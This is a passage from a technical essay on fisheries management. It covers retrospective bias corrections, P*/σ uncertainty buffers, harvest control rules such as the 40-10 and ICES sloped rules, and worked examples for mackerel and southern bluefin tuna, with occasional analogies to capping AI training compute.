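Legault and colleagues also tested whether replacing a rejected model with a simpler, survey-based method is an improvement. They simulated stocks in which missing catch or rising natural mortality had produced a strong retrospective pattern, then set catches for 40 years using each of twelve simple methods, a combination of eight of them, and an age-based model with the ρ adjustment.

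No method did best in every scenario. Several of the simple methods led to frequent, severe overfishing, and the adjusted age-based model outperformed a number of them. The simple methods use the same catch records and surveys as the rejected model, so whatever made that model wrong can make them wrong too. Rejecting a model is therefore worthwhile only if its replacement has been tested similarly.

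Another option is to average several models, in the hope that their errors partly cancel. In Huynh and colleagues' simulations, averaging two models mostly gave results between those of the individual models and did not prevent the cod crashes. Both models overestimated the recent stock, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

Analysts can also try to repair the model by letting natural mortality or survey catchability change over time, which state-space models are well suited to do. But a flexible model can account for the pattern by adjusting the wrong quantity. The northern cod model, for example, may treat unreported catch as natural deaths. Legault and colleagues warn that the wrong repair can lead to poor advice.

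An assessment model that misidentifies the cause of an error can still give safer advice than one that ignores the error. In a simulation of Gulf of Maine cod where unreported catch was the only source of error, the model that wrongly assumed a rise in natural mortality still let the stock rebuild to more than half the biomass that produces maximum sustainable yield. The model that correctly kept natural mortality constant did worse because it did not account for the missing catch.

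Analysts can build a set of models that each remove the pattern in a different way. Legault's *Rose vs. Rho* (2020) calls this the Rose approach and compares it with the ρ adjustment. The set of models shows how much the results depend on the explanation chosen for the pattern, but it takes a lot of work and can produce a wide range of histories for the same stock. The ρ adjustment is fast, but it leaves a sudden break between the last year and the years before it. Neither approach identifies the cause of the pattern, but Legault prefers the set of models where an agency has the time and expertise to maintain it.

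Edgar and colleagues suggest showing managers the curves from older assessments next to the newest one, which is cheaper than these remedies and works alongside any of them. A manager who sees that each of the previous four assessments ended in a recovery that later revisions removed has good reason to doubt a recovery in the newest one.

### Revisions to estimates of algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress have a much shorter revision history. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly factor for 2012–2023 at 2.8. That is 22% above the figure of about 2.3 implied by Whitfill's argument that compute and time are hard to separate, and 33% above the 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues got for the same years in 2025 by extrapolating to leading models. Both revisions are downward, but two revisions would agree in direction half the time by chance, and both lower figures are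 inside the original interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The revisions also come from changes of method, so they don't show how new data would change a fixed model's estimate. To test that, researchers would have to refit Ho and colleagues' scaling law to models released through 2022, then through 2021, and so on. Because the formula has one rate of progress for all years, a steady drift in that rate from one refit to the next would suggest that the true rate had been changing.

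If later work kept lowering the estimates, regulators who relied on them would have set training caps too low. A regulator who assumed a yearly factor of 2.8 when the truth was 2.1 would, after two years, hold developers to 56% of the intended effective compute. The regulator could correct the yearly factor by dividing it by (1 + ρ), but would have to do this before compounding, because the error grows with every year since the base year. When ρ is positive, this correction raises the cap. Huynh and colleagues note that the equivalent step in a fishery, raising the catch because ρ is negative, can be risky. A cautious regulator could tighten the cap after a few upward revisions to the estimated rate of progress, but wait for a longer run of downward revisions before loosening it.

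## Sizing the buffer for uncertainty

Dividing by (1 + ρ) helps when past estimates have mostly erred in one direction. When nobody can predict the direction of the error, managers set the limit below the best estimate by a margin called a buffer. In US fisheries, the buffer is the gap between the overfishing limit and the acceptable biological catch. Several regional councils calculate it from sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the estimate's error on a logarithmic scale, and P* (P-star), the probability managers agree to accept of exceeding the true limit.

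### The P* formula

Analysts assume that the true overfishing limit follows a lognormal distribution with the estimate as its median. The true limit is then as likely to be above the estimate as below it, and as likely to be less than half the estimate as more than double. If L is the true limit, L̂ the estimate and C the catch, the probability of overfishing is:

P(L < C) = Φ((ln C − ln L̂) ÷ σ)

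Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability equal to P* and solving for C gives the catch limit:

C = L̂ × exp(zσ)

Here z is the normal quantile of P*, which is 0 when P* is 0.5 and negative when P* is lower. If the estimated overfishing limit is 100,000 tonnes, σ is 0.36 and P* is 0.40, then z is −0.253 and the catch limit is 100,000 × exp(−0.091), or about 91,300 tonnes.

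| σ | Factor within which the true limit lies, with 68% probability | Multiplier at P* = 0.45 | Multiplier at P* = 0.40 | Multiplier at P* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The size of the buffer depends as much on the accepted risk, P*, as on the uncertainty, σ. At a P* of 0.45, raising σ from 0.36 to 2 lowers the multiplier only from 0.96 to 0.78, even though the true limit could then easily be a seventh of the estimate. Keeping σ at 0.36 and lowering P* to 0.05 reduces the multiplier to 0.55. Because the formula multiplies z by σ, lowering P* from 0.45 to 0.40, which doubles z, has the same effect as doubling σ. A law that capped training compute "with a margin for uncertainty" but didn't specify the accepted risk would leave much of the decision to whoever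 set P*.

P* also limits only how often overfishing happens, not how severe it is. With a P* of 0.40, there is a one-in-ten chance that the catch limit is at least 1.4 times the true limit when σ is 0.36, and almost eight times or more when σ is 2. Managers who worry about collapse therefore have reason to choose a lower P* when σ is large.

### Measuring sigma

Every assessment model produces a standard error for its own estimate, but this is usually too small to serve as σ, because it covers only the errors that the model includes. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the stated uncertainty is often smaller for poorly studied stocks than for well-studied ones, because analysts fix more values in advance when they have little data.

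Ralston and colleagues instead measured how much successive assessments of the same stock disagreed. The assessments had different authors, reviewers, data and software, so their disagreement reflects many of the choices that a single model's interval leaves out. Pacific whiting is among the best-studied fish on the US west coast, yet 15 assessments over 18 years put its 1985 spawning biomass at between 1.2 and 5.9 million tonnes.

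They collected 81 assessments of 17 stocks. For each stock and year, they averaged the logarithms of the biomass estimates and measured how far each assessment was from that average. The pooled deviations had a standard deviation of 0.36, equivalent to a typical error of about 37%, while the models' own standard errors averaged 18%. The gap was widest for shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish. Its latest model had a standard error of 9%, but the standard deviation across its three assessments was 0.92, largely because new information suggested that the fishery was catching a smaller share of the largest fish than analysts had assumed.

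Ralston and colleagues regard 0.36 as a lower bound because it leaves out errors in the forecast and in FMSY, and any error that successive assessments share.

*Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management* (Privitera-Johnson, 2019) dealt with part of this by comparing forecasts of the overfishing limit, which depends on the target fishing rate as well as on biomass. The method projects two or three assessments of a stock forward from the same past year, each with fishing at its own target rate. The spread between the projected limits gives σ.

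The scientific committee of the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages federal fisheries off the west coast, adopted a version of this. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) explains that one-year projections from 15 starting years gave a σ of 0.439. Only some of the stocks had suitable models, and under the older method those stocks had varied less than the full set (0.342 against 0.389). The committee therefore scaled the result up:

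σ = 0.439 × (0.389 ÷ 0.342) = 0.50

The estimate of σ is itself uncertain. Slides from the Pacific Fishery Management Council (2019) show that the same projections without random variation in recruitment gave 0.562 before scaling.

The committee also made σ grow as an assessment gets older, by 7.5% of its starting value each year. To find the rate, analysts projected each stock twice, once from the best estimate of its size and once from a lower one. They removed the same catches from both projections, using catches set as if the best estimate were right, and measured how quickly the two diverged. Under this rule, σ for a well-studied stock rises from 0.50 in the first year to 0.84 in the tenth. Short-lived fish need a faster rate. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Table of Scientific Uncertainty Buffers for Pacific Sardine* (2023) uses 31% a year, so σ for sardine nearly doubles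 in three years.

All this work had a modest effect on catches. At a P* of 0.45, raising σ from 0.36 to 0.50 increased the first-year cut from 4.4% to 6.1%. Also lowering P* to 0.40 would have increased the cut to 11.9%.

Other regions may need different values. In 2022, Bi and colleagues compared repeated assessments across several regions. The Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* reports that they found different amounts of variation by region and little evidence of bias from one assessment to the next. This is hard to reconcile with Edgar and colleagues' finding that older assessments overestimated relative biomass by 11.5% on average. The disagreement matters because the P* formula treats the estimate as the median of the possible true values. If estimates of the overfishing limit were also 11.5% too high, a fishery with a σ of 0.36 and a P*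 of 0.45 would have a 57% chance of overfishing.

### Who chooses sigma and who chooses P*

Scientists can estimate how wrong the estimates tend to be, but how much risk of overfishing to accept in exchange for a larger catch is a policy question that better data cannot settle. On the Pacific coast, the scientific committee recommends σ and the council chooses P*. The council also formally adopts the committee's σ, as the agenda for the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) shows. Ralston and colleagues think this division respects the roles of both the committee and the council.

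The division is imperfect because the committee set some values of σ by judgment. Most Pacific stocks have too few assessments to compare, so the committee doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for stocks with poor data. It based those multiples only on a consensus that less data cannot mean less uncertainty, without measurements to support them. The council then chose a P* of 0.45 for data-rich stocks and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the rest. With the original σ values, the cuts were 4% for data-rich stocks, 17% for those with moderate data and 31% for those with poor data.

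The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council also sets the acceptable risk and leaves scientific uncertainty to its committee (*Omnibus Acceptable Biological Catch and Risk Policy Framework Adjustment*, 2019). The Gulf Council chooses the buffer itself for some stocks in the Gulf of Mexico, with advice from its scientists (Gulf Council, 2011).

Some information could affect either number. The CCIEA Team (2024), a group of ecosystem scientists, gave the Pacific council separate options for using reports on ocean conditions to adjust σ or P*. A marine heatwave, for example, could justify a higher σ if it made the assessment less reliable, or a lower P* if the council wanted to be more careful with a stressed stock. Either change would reduce the catch, but scientists would decide whether to change σ and the council would decide whether to change P*.

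### Fixed fractions and low percentiles

A simpler buffer is a fixed fraction, such as fishing at 75% of FMSY. It requires no estimate of σ, but the risk of overfishing still depends on σ. A catch at 75% of the estimated overfishing limit corresponds to a P* of 0.21 if σ is 0.36, 0.39 if σ is 1, and 0.44 if σ is 2. A fixed fraction therefore gives less protection to stocks with more uncertain estimates.

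New England's groundfish managers use 75% of FMSY, the fishing mortality rate that produces the maximum sustainable yield, as their standard buffer. This buffer fails if the limit is overestimated by more than a third. In *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?*, Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019) looked back at stocks there whose target catches had turned out to be above the overfishing level. In many cases, the stock would have collapsed if the fleet had caught the whole target.

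Whale and marine mammal managers take a low percentile of an estimate instead of its median. Under the International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales, as Ralston and colleagues describe it, scientists calculate a probability distribution for the catch limit and set the limit close to the 40th percentile. The American formula for marine mammals is stricter. It gives the number of animals that people may kill each year, mostly by accident in fishing gear, before managers must act:

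potential biological removal = N_min × ½R_max × F_r

N_min is the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate, R_max is the population's maximum yearly growth rate, and F_r is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. If a survey estimates 10,000 dolphins with a 50% error, R_max is 4% and F_r is 0.5, then N_min is about 6,700 and the limit is 67 animals a year. A better survey that gave the same estimate with a 20% error would raise N_min to about 8,500 and the limit to 85. This gives a fishery that wants a higher limit a reason to support better surveys, whereas a fixed fraction does not.

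ICES instead adds its margin to the biomass reference point, setting a precautionary level above Blim. Managers can also use simulation to find the right amount of caution. In *Risk‑calibrated harvest control rules for applied fisheries under productivity shifts*, Ianelli (2026) simulated a pollock-like stock under two assumptions about how well it reproduces at low biomass, then chose a target fishing rate that limited the combined chance of ending below 20% of unfished biomass to 5%.

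### How buffers perform in simulations

Analysts can use simulations to check whether a P* of 0.40 keeps the risk of overfishing at 40%. *Fine-tuning the ABC control rule for Mid-Atlantic fisheries* (Wiedenmann, 2019) tested eight rules on summer flounder, scup and butterfish, extending a model of generic short-, medium- and long-lived species that Wiedenmann and colleagues published in 2017. A simulated assessment estimated the stock from noisy data every two or three years, the rule set the catch, and the fleet took exactly that amount. Wiedenmann ran the model 1,000 times for 30 years, with average, good and poor productivity. In the poor case, natural mortality was 25% higher and recruitment 25% lower.

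One rule used a P* of 0.40 whatever the size of the stock. Two others changed P* in steps. The remaining five lowered P* steadily as the stock shrank. One of these five is the council's current rule, which lowers P* from 0.40 at the target biomass to zero at 10% of the target.

The fixed rule did not always keep the risk of overfishing at the intended level. For summer flounder with poor productivity, overfishing occurred in more than half of the years. For butterfish, it occurred in 61% of years in the runs with good productivity, because the assessments overestimated the overfishing limit by more in those runs. The ramps kept overfishing of butterfish to between 10% and 19% of years.

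A ramp did not fully offset a fall in productivity, though. When productivity was poor, summer flounder became overfished in 87% of runs under the fixed rule and 71% under the most protective ramp. Wiedenmann judged that a ramp starting from a P* of 0.45 was the best compromise, because it gave relatively high catches with a low risk of overfishing. Lowering P* as the stock declined therefore helped more than starting from a stricter P*.

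*Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* (2022), by Mildenberger, Berg and colleagues, compares the two kinds of protection directly. They tested more than 80 rules on simulated stocks of anchovy, haddock and Greenland halibut, which represent fast, medium and slow life histories. Each stock had 35 years of fishing before the rules took effect. Some rules set the catch at a low percentile of its forecast distribution. Others used the median but reduced fishing whenever estimated biomass fell below a trigger level.

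The table compares four of the rules. Changes in yield are relative to the median rule, and risk refers to the stock falling below half the biomass that produces MSY.

| Rule | Anchovy | Haddock | Greenland halibut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, no trigger | Risk 32% | Risk 18% | Risk 10% |
| 25th percentile | Yield −8%, risk 16% | Yield −9%, risk 13% | Yield −8%, risk 6% |
| 5th percentile | Yield −38%, risk 8% | Yield −30%, risk 9% | Yield −26%, risk 4% |
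| Median, trigger at the biomass that produces MSY | Yield +10%, risk 18% | Yield −4%, risk 8% | Yield −4%, risk 4% |

For haddock and halibut, the trigger protected the stock about as well as the 5th-percentile buffer, with a small fraction of the loss in catch. A percentile buffer reduces the catch every year, even when the stock is large, while a trigger reduces it only when the stock seems to be in trouble. For anchovy, the trigger increased the yield, but the 5th-percentile buffer reduced the risk much further.

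The trigger made catches less steady. For haddock, the study's index of year-to-year variation in yield was 0.30 under the median rule, 0.42 with the trigger and 0.25 with the 5th-percentile buffer. A trigger also depends on a biomass estimate, which can be wrong. If the assessment misses a decline, the trigger does nothing, whereas a percentile buffer still reduces the catch.

### What buffers cost

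Fishing companies object that buffers make them give up catch that, by the best estimate, they could safely take. In the first year, the catch falls by the full amount of the cut. The loss shrinks later, because the fish left in the sea grow and breed. In the logistic example, with an MSY of 100,000 tonnes, fishing at 75% of FMSY lets the stock settle at 625,000 tonnes instead of 500,000 and yields 93,750 tonnes a year. A 25% cut in the fishing rate thus reduces the long-term catch by about 6%. The loss rises quickly with larger cuts, reaching 36% when fishing at 40% of FMSY. Where a fleet regularly leaves part of its quota uncaught, as with Dover sole off the Pacific coast, a small buffer may not reduce the catch at all.

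A better objection is that managers may count the same uncertainty more than once. An analyst may choose a pessimistic recruitment assumption, reviewers may ask for a ρ adjustment, the committee may apply a P* buffer, and the council may then set its target lower still. Some of these steps overlap, because a σ measured from disagreement between assessments already includes some of the revisions that a ρ adjustment corrects.

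Mildenberger and colleagues' results show that buffers add up when a rule applies several at once. Some of their rules took the 25th percentile of three quantities: the forecast catch, the stock's relative biomass and its relative fishing mortality. For haddock, this cut the yield by 25% and lowered the risk to 8%, about the same protection as a single buffer at the 5th percentile. The single buffer reduced the yield slightly more, so combining the three was a reasonably efficient way to reduce the risk. But a manager who chose the 25th percentile each time, thinking it moderate, would end up with a very strict rule.

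The same thing can happen with informal cuts. If three groups in turn each take 15% off a limit, 61% of it remains. With a σ of 0.5, that corresponds to a P* of about 0.16, which none of them chose. Analysts can avoid this by giving their best estimate without any hidden margin, so that the council can make the whole allowance for scientific uncertainty in one step.

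## Writing the harvest control rule

A buffer keeps the limit some distance below the best estimate. Managers also have to decide how the limit should change when the stock grows or shrinks. They do this with a harvest control rule, a formula they agree on before they see the estimate. Most rules have the same five parts:

- The input is the estimate or index of stock size.
- The target rate is the fishing rate for a healthy stock, often FMSY or a little less.
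- The trigger is the stock size below which the fishing rate, or the catch, starts to fall.
- The slope is how steeply it falls.
- The cut-off is the stock size at which fishing stops.

Countries put the cut-off in different places. *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management* (Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez, 2024) describes three policies. New Zealand normally stops all fishing at a quarter of the biomass that produces MSY or a tenth of the unfished biomass, whichever is higher. Australia stops targeted fishing at a fifth of the unfished biomass. The US guidelines require a rebuilding plan at about half the biomass that produces MSY but set no national cut-off.

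### Four rules compared

The simplest rule sets the same catch every year. A constant-rate rule takes the same share of the stock every year, so the catch rises and falls with the stock. The sloped rule that ICES uses keeps the fishing rate constant when the stock is above the trigger and lowers the rate in proportion to the stock when it is below the trigger.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Coast Groundfish FMP* (2023) sets out the 40-10 rule, which lowers the catch limit in a straight line once a stock falls below 40% of its unfished biomass, reaching zero at 10%. Flatfish are more productive, so their limit starts falling at 25% and reaches zero at 5%. The council applies the rule in addition to its P* buffer. Once a stock falls below 25% of its unfished size (12.5% for flatfish), the rule applies only until the council has written a rebuilding plan.

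The table applies the four rules to the logistic stock used earlier, which has an unfished biomass of 1,000,000 tonnes and an MSY of 100,000 tonnes. The target rate is 20% a year, both triggers are at 400,000 tonnes, and there is no buffer.

| Stock (t) | Surplus production (t) | Constant catch (t) | Constant rate (t) | Sloped rule (t) | 40-10 rule (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
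| 250,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 31,250 | 40,000 |
| 120,000 | 42,200 | 100,000 | 24,000 | 7,200 | 5,300 |

If the estimates are right, every rule except the constant catch lets a depleted stock grow. The slope matters more when the estimates are wrong. Suppose the true stock is 120,000 tonnes and the assessment puts it at 250,000. The constant rate then allows a catch of 50,000 tonnes, more than the stock produces, so it shrinks. The 40-10 rule allows 40,000, and the stock barely grows. The sloped rule allows 31,250, and the stock gains about 11,000 tonnes.

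A slope also magnifies small errors in the stock estimate. If the assessment overestimates a stock of 120,000 tonnes by 10%, the catch is 10% too high under the constant rate, 21% too high under the sloped rule and 60% too high under the 40-10 rule. The extra tonnage is small, but the fleet's quota can swing widely from year to year for no biological reason.

For short-lived species, whose numbers depend almost entirely on the latest recruits, ICES uses a different rule, which reserves a minimum biomass for spawning and lets the fleet catch the rest. The rule often also caps F, because large stocks are harder to estimate.

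### The mackerel calculation for 2026

The 2026 mackerel advice shows how the ICES rule works in practice. ICES starts from Blim, which is 3,067,017 tonnes, and adds a margin for uncertainty to get the precautionary biomass:

precautionary biomass = Blim × exp(1.65 × σ) = 3,067,017 × exp(1.65 × 0.179) ≈ 4.12 million tonnes

ICES uses the exact figure, 4,119,337 tonnes, as the trigger. The factor 1.65 comes from the normal distribution. If σ is right, a stock estimated to be exactly at the trigger has a 5% chance of being below Blim. But the σ used here, 0.179, is half the 0.36 that Ralston and colleagues found by comparing successive assessments of Pacific stocks. With a σ of 0.36, the trigger would have been about 5.6 million tonnes.

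The estimated SSB for 2025 was 2,740,823 tonnes, well below the trigger, so the rule reduces F in proportion:

F = FMSY × SSB ÷ trigger = 0.191 × 2,740,823 ÷ 4,119,337 = 0.127

Applying this rate to the forecast number of fish at each age gives a catch of 299,010 tonnes. For a stock between Blim and the trigger, the calculation would end there.

Mackerel was below Blim, so ICES had to check whether that catch would let the stock recover. It forecast an SSB of 2,964,353 tonnes for 2027, still below Blim. Under an extra clause for such cases, ICES looks for the fishing rate that gives the stock a 50% chance of being above Blim at the end of the forecast. For mackerel that rate was 0.072, which reduced the catch to 174,357 tonnes.

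The clause had a large effect because one year's catch makes little difference to a stock of this size. In the forecast, each tonne left in the sea in 2026 added about 0.8 tonnes to the SSB in 2027, so raising the 2027 forecast by 3.5% meant cutting the catch by 42%. If the forecast had been 3.5% higher, the clause would not have reduced the catch. If it had been 5% lower, even a closed fishery would have left the stock below Blim, and the rule would have led to a catch of zero. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the 2025 SSB, whose 95% interval ran from 28% below the estimate to 38% above it.

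ICES advises zero catch when no catch level can meet the condition. It gave this advice for 2026 for cod in the western English Channel and southern Celtic Seas because it calculated that the stock would still be below Blim in 2027 even without any fishing.

The advice also lists what other catches would do to the mackerel stock:

| Basis for the 2026 catch | F | Catch (t) | Forecast SSB in 2027 (million t) | Chance of being below Blim in 2027 |
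|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fishing | 0 | 0 | 3.22 | 39% |
| Extra clause (the advice) | 0.072 | 174,357 | 3.07 | 50% |
| Sloped rule alone | 0.127 | 299,010 | 2.96 | 57% |
| FMSY with no reduction | 0.191 | 435,390 | 2.85 | 65% |
| Same F as in 2025 | 0.29 | 630,387 | 2.69 | 75% |
| Same catch as in 2025 | 0.36 | 755,143 | 2.59 | 79% |

The last two rows show why a constant catch is risky for a declining stock, because the fleet would have to fish harder to land the same tonnage as in 2025. Every extra 100,000 tonnes raises the risk by between three and six percentage points, with no sudden jump to mark a safe limit, so the 50% standard is a policy choice.

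Other policies are much stricter. Stockholm University's *ICES headline advice does not suffice for sustainable fisheries* points out that the EU's plan for the Baltic requires ministers to keep the chance of a stock falling below Blim under 5%. For central Baltic herring in 2024, ICES listed catches of 41,706 to 52,459 tonnes, based on the fishing rates in the same plan. ICES forecast a 29% chance that the stock would be below Blim even at the lower catch, and even closing the fishery would not have met the 5% standard. A 5% standard would also have closed the mackerel fishery. When a stock is near Blim and the estimate is uncertain, a strict limit on short-term risk often amounts to a ban on fishing.

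### Why managers agree on the rule first

Before the estimate arrives, nobody knows whether the stock will be above or below the trigger, so managers can discuss how much risk to accept without knowing how each choice will affect their own fleet's catch next year. Once they have the estimate, every delegation can calculate how many tonnes it would gain or lose from a change in the slope.

Kvamsdal and colleagues argue that a rule makes politicians state their long-term preferences and reduces short-term pressure on the yearly decision. It also makes unpopular cuts easier to defend. But they found that all six fisheries they examined had provisions that weakened the link between the catch and the state of the stock. The rule for Northeast Arctic cod, for example, included a clause that raised the catch whenever the calculated F was below 0.3.

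The states that fish mackerel had not agreed on a harvest control rule in 2025, so ICES used its default rule. In the agreed record of their talks on the 2026 limit, published by the UK Government, four of them said they wanted a strategy of their own in operation by autumn 2026.

Even a detailed rule leaves room for judgement. The 2024 wording of the ICES rule also calls for zero catch when the forecast for a stock below Blim is "highly sensitive" to assumptions such as recruitment. In its mackerel advice, ICES acknowledged that the forecast was sensitive to assumed recruitment but still advised a catch. A stricter reading of the rule could have closed the fishery. The formula also left open the choice of recruitment years, which caused the dispute described earlier.

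A rule cannot determine where Blim should be, either. The mackerel Blim is based on three years of good recruitment, when the SSB was 2.29 million tonnes (2002), 3.39 million (2004) and 3.58 million (2005), and it is close to their average. Someone could argue for using 2002 alone, because the stock was at its smallest that year and still produced 12 billion two-year-olds. The 2025 stock would then have been above Blim, and with the same σ and FMSY, the sloped rule would have given a catch of roughly 390,000 tonnes, more than double the advice. One good year may be luck, so the average is easier to defend, but choosing it is still a judgement about how much evidence is enough. A legislature setting a ceiling on effective compute would have to make the same kind of judgement, even if it had a formula for adjusting the cap.

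The target rate can be wrong too. The Pacific Fishery Management Council defines its rates by their effect on reproduction. At F45%, an average female produces 45% of the eggs she would without fishing. In the early 1990s the council's standard rate was F35%. It changed the rate for rockfish to F40% in 1997 and to F50% from 2001, as studies showed that these stocks were much less productive than similar species elsewhere. Some could not have survived fishing at the earlier rates, which contributed to their decline in the 1990s.

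### Rules that use an index

The mackerel rule depends on an assessment model, so a benchmark review that changes the model can change the catch. Managers can avoid this by basing the rule on data such as a survey index or a catch rate. The best-known example is southern bluefin tuna, managed by the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). Its members disagreed about the state of the stock and how to assess it, and their decision-making broke down. In 2011 they adopted a formula for calculating the TAC, and in 2019 replaced it with the current one, the Cape Town Procedure. Scientists still do a full assessment every three years to check whether the stock is rebuilding, but they do not use it to calculate the TAC.

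The procedure has three inputs:

- Gene-tagging measures the number of two-year-olds. Scientists take tissue from young fish, release them, and look for the same DNA in the catch a year later. If they sampled T fish at release and S fish in the catch, and found R matches, the estimate is T × S ÷ R. For 2017 that was 6,480 × 11,932 ÷ 67, or about 1.15 million fish.
- The catch rate of Japanese longline vessels measures the ages that those vessels catch.
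- Close-kin data track the adults. Scientists search DNA samples for parents and offspring and for half-siblings. The fewer related pairs they find in a given number of comparisons, the more adults there must be. This step uses a small population model, so the procedure is not entirely free of models.

A formula combines the three:

new TAC = current TAC × (1 + catch-rate term + close-kin term) × gene-tagging multiplier

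CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the TAC calculation for 2027–2029. The gene-tagging average was 1.83 million fish, inside the neutral zone of 1 to 2.6 million, so its multiplier was 1. The catch-rate average was 1.99, above the upper threshold of 1.42, so its term was 0.9 × (1.99 ÷ 1.42 − 1), or 0.361. The close-kin term was 0.008. The total multiplier was therefore about 1.37, which would have added 7,633 tonnes to the TAC of 20,647. But a clause limits each change to 3,000 tonnes, so the new TAC was 23,647.

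Anyone with the three inputs can repeat this calculation, and a new assessment model would not change the thresholds. But almost all of the increase came from commercial catch rates, the kind of data that misled scientists about northern cod. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025) notes that the recent values reflected high catch rates in areas where nobody had fished before and more catches of small fish. The latest value was at the edge of the range scientists had simulated when testing the procedure.

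The procedure lets the scientific committee declare exceptional circumstances and recommend a different TAC if the data fall outside the tested range. According to CCSBT, the committee kept the TAC unchanged in 2012 despite a very low aerial survey result, because tests had shown that the formula could cope with low recruitment. In 2026 the committee declared exceptional circumstances over the high catch rate but judged the risk to be low, and the members adopted the 23,647 tonnes. The 2026 assessment supports that judgement. CCSBT reports that the stock's reproductive capacity had risen from 23% to 28% of its unfished level in three years, and that fishing mortality was about 55% of the MSY rate.

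An index-based rule also depends on somebody collecting the same data every year. The formula adopted in 2011 used an aerial survey that ended in 2017, and the commission had to design a new procedure. The pandemic then prevented gene-tagging in 2020. The current formula skips missing years, but by 2025 nobody had tested how they affect its results.

### Which rules cope best with error

*Evaluation of Alternative Harvest Control Rules for New England Groundfish* (Mazur, Cadrin and colleagues, 2021) tested four rules on simulated cod and haddock stocks, running each scenario 1,000 times. The first rule lowered F gradually once the stock fell below half the biomass that produces MSY. The second only stepped F down from 75% to 70% of FMSY. The third was a P* rule, and the fourth added a change limit to the first.

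When the assessment model was correct, all four rules eventually rebuilt the depleted cod stock, and the step rule took the longest. The simulations then doubled the cod's natural mortality from 0.2 to 0.4 while the assessment still assumed 0.2. Every rule then led to overfishing, the step rule most of all, and none rebuilt the stock. For haddock, which was abundant, the gradual, P* and step rules gave similar results because the stock was above the trigger. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the kind of error in the assessment affected overfishing more than the choice of rule did. A gradual slope limits the damage from a bad assessment, but it can't make up for a model whose biological assumptions are badly wrong.

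Da-Rocha and colleagues approached the question mathematically. In their model, managers choose a rule and an imaginary opponent then picks the most harmful pattern of recruitment that is still close to what the data suggest. A constant fishing rate does badly against this opponent. The robust rule has a steeper slope and a higher cut-off than the ordinary one, and a simple version of it is:

F ÷ FMSY = 2 × (B ÷ BMSY) − 1

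BMSY is the biomass that produces MSY. A stock at 75% of that level gets half the normal fishing rate, and fishing stops if the stock falls to 50%. For the logistic stock in the first table, the cut-off would be 250,000 tonnes. The 40-10 rule still allows a catch of 40,000 tonnes at that biomass.

This result supports a slope but is weaker evidence for a steep one. Recruitment is the only uncertain quantity in the model, so the model leaves out errors in the estimate of the current stock. A steep slope magnifies those errors. The simulations by Mildenberger and colleagues, described in the section on buffers, included such errors and also supported a trigger, though it made catches less stable.

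### When the sea changes

All these rules compare the stock with fixed reference points, usually based on decades of data. If the sea becomes less productive, the stock may be unable to reach the old values. ICES (2025) reports that many stocks in the Celtic Seas have had poor recruitment and are declining, even though fishing mortality has fallen over the past decade. It also reports that a growing number are below Blim. Fishing companies can reasonably object to a closure that would not bring the stock back to a level it reached under different conditions.

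In the logistic example, an outdated target rate can destroy the stock if the rule has no slope, whereas an outdated trigger reduces the catch only slightly. Suppose the stock's growth rate r halves, from 0.4 to 0.2, and managers don't notice. A constant rate of 20% now eventually destroys the stock. Under the sloped rule, the stock settles at about 286,000 tonnes and yields 41,000 tonnes a year, compared with a possible 50,000. If r instead stays the same but the sea can support only 600,000 tonnes of fish rather than 1,000,000, the sloped rule with its old trigger yields about 59,000 tonnes a year out of a possible 60,000. A fixed Blim with a strict recovery clause could reduce the catch far more, because it might keep the fishery closed indefinitely.

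One answer is to use dynamic reference points. Analysts estimate how large the stock would be today if nobody had fished it, given the recruitment that actually occurred, and use that estimate instead of the unfished biomass from the distant past. The trigger and cut-off then change with the estimate.

Managers risk lowering the standard for a stock that overfishing has depleted. If analysts wrongly attribute the decline to the environment and cut their estimate of the unfished biomass from 1,000,000 to 600,000 tonnes, a trigger at 40% of that level drops from 400,000 to 240,000 tonnes. A stock of 250,000 tonnes is then above the trigger, and the sloped rule raises its catch from 31,250 to 50,000 tonnes although the number of fish has not increased. Poor recruitment can result from a warmer sea, too few spawners or both, and a short run of data rarely shows which. Managers can reduce the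 risk if they lower the target rate as soon as productivity seems to fall, but lower Blim and the trigger only after a benchmark review has found good evidence that the change will last.

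## Limiting year-to-year changes

Under a harvest control rule, the catch limit changes whenever the estimate does, and a slope makes the changes larger. Many rules therefore include a change limit, which restricts how much the catch limit may change from one year to the next.

Fleets and processors want limits on year-to-year changes because they commit money for many years at a time. A plant that can handle 100,000 tonnes of fish a year will process 200,000 tonnes over two years if the fleet lands 100,000 each year. If landings alternate between 150,000 and 50,000 tonnes, the two-year total is the same, but the plant can process only 150,000 tonnes of it. Cuts to different species can also coincide. Quentin reports that when ICES advised a 70% cut for mackerel in 2025, it also advised cuts of 40% for blue whiting and 22% for boarfish, so boats that fish for all three had little to switch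 to.

### Why managers should not follow every movement

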